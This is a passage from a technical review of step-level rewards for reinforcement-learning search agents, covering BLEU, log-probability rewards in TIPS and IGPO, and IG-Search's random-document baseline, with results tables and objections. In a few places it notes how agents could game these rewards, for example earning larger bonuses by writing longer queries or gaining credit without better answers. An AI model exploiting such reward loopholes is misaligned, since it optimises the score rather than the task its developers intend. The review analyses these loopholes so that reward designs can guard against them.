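These experiments gave one reward per response, so they support using BLEU as the final score but do not test difference rewards. The agreement figures also come from pairs of responses by different models. Two successive drafts by the same model are usually more alike, and BLEU may be less reliable at ranking them. The problem is harder for search agents, because their references often have only two to four words. One accidental match added 0.33 to the score in the birth-date example, but it would barely change the score of a response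 several hundred words long.

### Using the probability of the reference answer

Developers can keep the difference reward but replace M with another score. TIPS and IGPO, for example, use the log-probability that a model gives to the reference answer. Changes in this score telescope just as changes in F1 do.

In the birth-date example, suppose the probability of "April 14, 1955" is 0.0001 at the start, 0.01 once the agent knows the director's name, and 0.9 once it has found the date. The log-probability rises by 4.6 after the first search and 4.5 after the second. Both searches get about the same credit, and the calculation doesn't use a guessed date. Plain probability would rise by only 0.01 and then by 0.89.

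TIPS counts every accepted answer, so evidence for any accepted wording raises the score. Xie and colleagues train with γ = 1 and λ = 1, which keeps the full reward-to-go. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, TIPS improved on PPO mainly on questions that need several facts. Exact match rose by 8.5 points on HotpotQA, 10.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 8.1 on MuSiQue, but by no more than 1.4 on the other four benchmarks. Across the five models tested, the relative improvement ranged from 7.3% for Qwen3-4B to 34.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

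The theory allows any value of α, the weight on the step rewards, but in practice the choice mattered a great deal. Xie and colleagues adjusted α during training to keep the average step reward within a target range. The table shows the change in exact match relative to PPO:

| Target for the average step reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.05 | +1.4% | 0% (training crashed) | 0% |
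| 0.05 to 0.3 | +7.3% | +11.9% | +11.4% |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | −3.4% | +3.1% | 0% |

A larger α amplifies both the useful part of the potential and its errors, and those errors can make training worse than no step rewards at all. Xie and colleagues also tried a version that compares each state with the best earlier one and discards negative changes. It reached an average exact match of 35.20, compared with 37.28 for PPO without step rewards and 40.93 for step rewards from ordinary differences in the same ablation.

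IGPO takes the average log-probability per token of a single reference answer. Wang and colleagues tested it with and without the reward for the final answer's F1:

| Reward | Average F1, 3 billion parameters | Average F1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer's F1 | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Changes in log-probability | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| Both, with plain probability instead | 48.0 | 59.4 |

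The combination was much better than either reward alone. To check that the agents had not merely learned to guess, Wang and colleagues took questions that both the IGPO agent and one trained only on final answers had answered correctly. They removed the final answers from the transcripts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter agents, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO agent's transcripts and 89.0% of the other agent's.

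These gains are far larger than those in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, where IGPO beat a final-answer reward in only one of five settings. Wang and colleagues trained with live Google searches, so the agents in the two studies also had different material to retrieve.

IGPO does not subtract the last log-probability when the agent answers, so before normalisation its undiscounted rewards add up to the final answer's F1 plus the overall change in log-probability. Training favours evidence that makes the reference answer more probable, even if the agent's own answer doesn't improve.

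### Comparing with random documents

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, object that a change between turns mixes the effects of the model's reasoning, its query and the retrieved documents. To isolate the query, they compare the retrieved documents with random ones. For search t, the program computes L_t, the log-probability of the reference answer given everything up to and including that search. It then replaces that search's documents, and the model's summary of them, with material from other questions, and averages the resulting log-probabilities to get L′_t. The information gain is

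L_t − L′_t

The earlier searches keep their real documents in both terms. The gains add up to L_T − L_0 if L′_t always equals L_{t−1}, meaning that random documents don't change the log-probability from its value before the search. In general they do, so the sum contains a leftover term from every step.

Suppose the agent has already found the answer and L is −0.5. It repeats the search, gets the same documents, and L stays at −0.5. Random documents in their place might distract the model and lower L to −1.2. The repeated search then has a gain of 0.7 over random documents, although the change from the previous step is 0.

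Liang and colleagues do not sum these gains over later steps either. They multiply each search's gain by a weight and add it to the GRPO advantage of that query's words. A search that only prepares for a later one therefore gets credit for the later gain only through the reward for the whole response.

Several adjustments keep training stable. The program sets gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, compresses values above 3, and divides the bonus by the number of tokens in the query. Without that division, the model could get a larger bonus by writing longer queries. The program also multiplies negative gains by 0.1, because full penalties could lead the model to stop searching. Dropping negative gains entirely worked less well than scaling them down.

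With Qwen2.5-3B, IG-Search reached an average exact match of 43.0 over seven benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for the best method with one reward per response and 42.1 for GiGPO, which also assigns credit per step. Training steps took about 6.4% longer. So a reward can help even if it doesn't telescope, but without the algebraic guarantee, only experiments can show whether it leads to unwanted behaviour.

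### Objections to scoring by probability

Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods measure something the agent never does, because a search agent decides for itself when to stop and answer. To measure the reference's probability partway through, IGPO inserts a sentence saying there is now enough information, followed by the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that inserting the sentence takes the stopping decision away from the agent, but that without it the answer would appear in a context the model is not used to. The objection also applies in part to OASES, whose prompt requires a concise answer from every state, however little evidence the agent has.

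They also object that a higher probability doesn't always mean a better answer. In the example above, the first search raised the probability of the right date from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the agent would still have answered wrongly 99% of the time. The *CIGPO* figures mentioned earlier are somewhat reassuring, because the average information gain for partly correct answers, 3.28, falls between the averages for wrong and mostly correct ones. But completely wrong answers still have about half the gain of mostly correct ones, so the two measures are far from interchangeable.

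Changing the score does not fix a wrong or incomplete reference. Wang and colleagues give the example of a training question, "Who is the author of Childhood?", whose reference answer is "Leo Tolstoy". The agent found a memoir of the same name by Nathalie Sarraute and named her, which is a valid answer to the question as asked. Its answer got an F1 of 0, and its search received an information gain of −0.81. They identify such ambiguous questions as the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than training on final answers alone, which happened on 3.6% of test questions. IGPO did better on 48.3%.

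They conclude that the step rewards amplify errors in the references. This is because the reference affects IGPO's total reward through both the final F1 and the last log-probability, which remains when the step rewards are added up. Subtracting that log-probability would remove the second effect, but the agent would still get 0 for naming Sarraute, as it would with a final-answer reward.
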